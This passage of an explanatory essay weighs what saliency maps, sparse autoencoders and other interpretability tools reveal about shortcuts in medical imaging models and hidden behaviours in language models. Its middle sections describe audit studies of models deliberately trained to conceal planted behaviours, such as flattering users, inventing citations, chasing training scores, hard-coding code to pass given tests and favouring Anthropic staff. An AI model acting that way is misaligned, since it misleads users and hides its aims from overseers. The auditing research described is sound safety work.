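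The chest score is crude because it counts attribution anywhere in the chest as sensible, so a network that detects a collapsed lung from the drain a doctor has already inserted would pass. The study also looks for wrong predictions rather than shortcuts, and a model that uses a shortcut can be right most of the time. Its results are therefore a stronger objection to showing a heatmap beside every diagnosis than to using maps to audit a model before it enters a hospital.

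The study also found an error that a saliency map couldn't have revealed. At Stanford the convolutional network still ranked patients well by their risk of fluid in the lungs (oedema), but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital was wrong there, so the share of cases the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Poverty models have the same weakness when they order villages correctly but put too many above the poverty line.

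### One disease as a shortcut to another

Many X-ray models now predict several diseases, and sick patients often have more than one. A model can then use the visible signs of one disease to predict another. Those signs are legitimate evidence for the first disease but a shortcut for the second, so reviewers have to judge the saliency map for each disease separately.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (*RoentMod*, 2026) looked for such shortcuts by editing X-rays. Given a written instruction, their program adds a disease to a real X-ray and keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists found about 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and recorded how existing models' predictions changed. In every model, predictions also changed for diseases that the researchers hadn't added. In Ark+, a foundation model for X-rays, an added lung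 mass raised the predictions for all the tested conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles.

Some of these increases may be correct, because an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of the images to which the program was supposed to add only another disease, and in 92% of those with added oedema. The two foundation models also tended to predict oedema whatever disease the researchers had added, which might be a response to traces of the editing. Regenerating an image without adding a disease would show how large that effect is.

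The edits had already shown that adding a disease changed the prediction, and the maps supported this finding. For one model, the maps showed attribution on the added disease instead of on the part of the chest where the predicted disease would normally be.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real and edited X-rays together. Its AUC rose by 3 to 19% in internal tests, and by 1 to 11% for five of the six diseases in external tests. But because each edited image contained only one added disease, the model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

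### Why general-purpose models are harder to check

With six diseases, there are 30 ways one could be a shortcut to another, and a radiologist could check them all. Nobody can do this for a language model that answers medical questions, writes code and marks essays, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the request, and the possible requests are unlimited. For example, a user's profession is a good reason to change the level of detail in an answer about drug doses, but it should not raise the mark on an essay.

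Many of the features also have no single location in the input. An attribution map for a language model scores the words of the prompt instead of pixels. A model might agree with users who sound confident, but confidence is spread through a whole conversation, much as haze is spread over an image. The map might highlight the words "I'm sure", but a model without this habit would also need those words to understand the message.

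Sometimes the input contains nothing suspicious. If training has biased a model towards one country's interests, the bias will affect its answers to ordinary questions about trade. A saliency map would probably highlight the names of the countries whether or not the model was biased, because the bias is in the model's weights.

Researchers therefore also try to name features inside the network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activations h from a few active features z:

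$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ, and the second keeps most features at zero. The formula doesn't require the features to make sense to people, so someone has to name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. A name can fit those inputs but describe something that only tends to appear alongside what the feature responds to, and a highlighted roof in a saliency map has the same weakness.

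Sparse autoencoders can work well when people know the shortcut. In skin images, a network can treat a coloured bandage as a sign that a tumour is harmless, because bandages appear with half of the harmless tumours in a standard collection but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a repair in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They found the autoencoder features that correlated most with bandages and set 1% of the features to zero. With 25 labelled images from each of four groups, accuracy on malignant tumours with bandages rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for one type of network and from 38.6% to 52.8% for another. Because the researchers changed the network and measured the result, this was also an intervention test. But they had to know about the bandages to label the images.

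AI agents can do some of the inspection if the task is clear. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), agents look at the X-ray patches that most activate a feature and rate how spurious the feature is from 0 to 10. Their instructions identify the disease as a collapsed lung and list medical devices and image borders as examples of spurious cues. Someone auditing a general-purpose model would have no such list to give the agents.

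### Searching language models for planted behaviours

Researchers have adapted the planted-shortcut test to language models. They train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

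A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and supplies 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and further training has made it less likely to disclose the behaviour. The investigator can always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. It makes ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeds if another model judges any of them correct.

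| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with help | The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without help | The investigator has to think of every prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
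| Petri summaries | Another AI auditor has already tested the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the activations pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Help" here means a second language model that writes many different prompts. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, only more control over its text than an ordinary chat window offers. Tools that read or changed the internals sometimes helped with the easier models, but sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. (Both the investigator and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models it examined are well behind current ones, so today's success rates could be different.)

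Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases, which the averages hide. One model expressed doubts about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because it got ideas for questions from features related to regulation and criticism of government. With two of the assisted text tools, it discovered the behavior in 15 runs each.

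In another case, the investigator failed to discover that the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed the right evidence, features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone reading a saliency map also has to turn a highlighted feature into a suspicion they can test.

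None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups gave the investigator attribution scores for the words of a prompt, so the benchmark can't be used to compare input attribution with sparse autoencoders or plain questioning. One of its cases suggests where such scores would help. A model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone, but did so in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another after making the model write messages as a user. In many of these messages, the user said they worked at Anthropic.

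An attribution map could then have shown that the employer's name affected the feedback, but sending the same message with a different employer's name would have shown this more directly. Before anyone thought of Anthropic employees, the prompts didn't contain the name, so a map couldn't have highlighted it.

A newer tool translates a model's activations into ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test of the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation shows up in dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Agents with the tool found that motivation more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the training data.

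The tool consists of two networks, one that writes a short description of an activation and one that rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual measure of success has the same formula as R² and is about 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude models.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the first network wrote "rich" for every poor village and "poor" for every rich one. The second network could still learn to rebuild every activation perfectly. Training steps that keep the descriptions close to normal English make such a reversal unlikely, but the reconstruction score would not reveal it. The 0.99 correlation in the Tanzanian study had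 the same weakness.

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by changing the model. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found evidence that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of check takes a lot of work for each prompt, so people look for easier ways to explain a model's answers.

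Šekrst and Geld also worry that a regulator will treat the absence of an alarming description as proof that the model is safe. People can make the same mistake with an attribution map that looks clean.

### What a clean map is worth

How reassuring a clean map should be depends on how often readers miss bad models and how often they suspect good ones. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the maps, that a model relies on a shortcut. Let t be the share of such models that readers flag, and f the share of sound models that they flag. The chance of a shortcut after a clean map is

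$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut, so p is 30%. The table compares weak readers, whose rates come from the invented stripe audit, with much better readers.

| Readers flag | Shortcut models that look clean | Sound models that look clean | Chance of a shortcut after a clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 shortcut models, 5 of 10 sound ones | 120 | 350 | 26% |
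| 9 of 10 shortcut models, 1 of 10 sound ones | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |

With the weak readers, a clean map lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 30% to 26%, which should hardly change a hospital's decision. With the better readers, the chance falls to 4.5%. Whether that is low enough depends on what an error would do to a patient.

Looking at more maps of the same model may not help much. If ten clean results were independent, even the weak readers could reduce the chance of missing a shortcut to about 4.4%. But the results are far from independent, because if the maps can't show haze in one image, they probably can't show it in the other nine. A different kind of test, such as editing the images, is more likely to catch what the maps missed.

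Most estimates of t come from planted shortcuts, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that, in language models, a short extra round of training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a problem that develops over all of training may be more spread out. The method of planting also made a large difference in their results. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of models of the easiest type and 22.2% of models of the hardest.

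Images have a similar problem, since experimenters often plant tags and watermarks with sharp edges. Researchers have found natural shortcuts with maps, but nobody can count the ones the maps missed, so these findings don't show how often maps reveal natural shortcuts. Suppose 30% of models have shortcuts, and readers flag 9 of 10 models with planted shortcuts, 6 of 10 with natural ones and 1 of 10 sound models. A model with a clean map would then have a 16% chance of containing a natural shortcut, compared with the 4.5% we would calculate from the detection rate for planted ones.

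### The case for keeping maps

Saliency maps are easy to produce, and they have revealed real faults. DeGrave and colleagues learned that their COVID-19 networks were unreliable when the networks failed on X-rays from Spain, but the maps drew their attention to the letters and the patients' shoulders. Without the maps, they would have had to choose what to edit from everything visible in an X-ray.

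Saliency maps are less useful for choosing which models to test. Of the 1,000 models above, the weak readers would flag 530, including 180 of the 300 with shortcuts. Testing 530 models chosen at random would catch about 159 of the 300, so using the maps would catch only about 21 more. With better readers, testing 340 models would catch 270.

Saliency maps are more useful when pooled across many images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. Achara and colleagues developed a rank comparison that pools maps across a whole dataset.

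### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give users, such as hospitals, enough information to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe saliency maps. It also requires human oversight and gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. Saporta and colleagues mention an argument that an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already implies a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so a European programme like Togo's could fall under it. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to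 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
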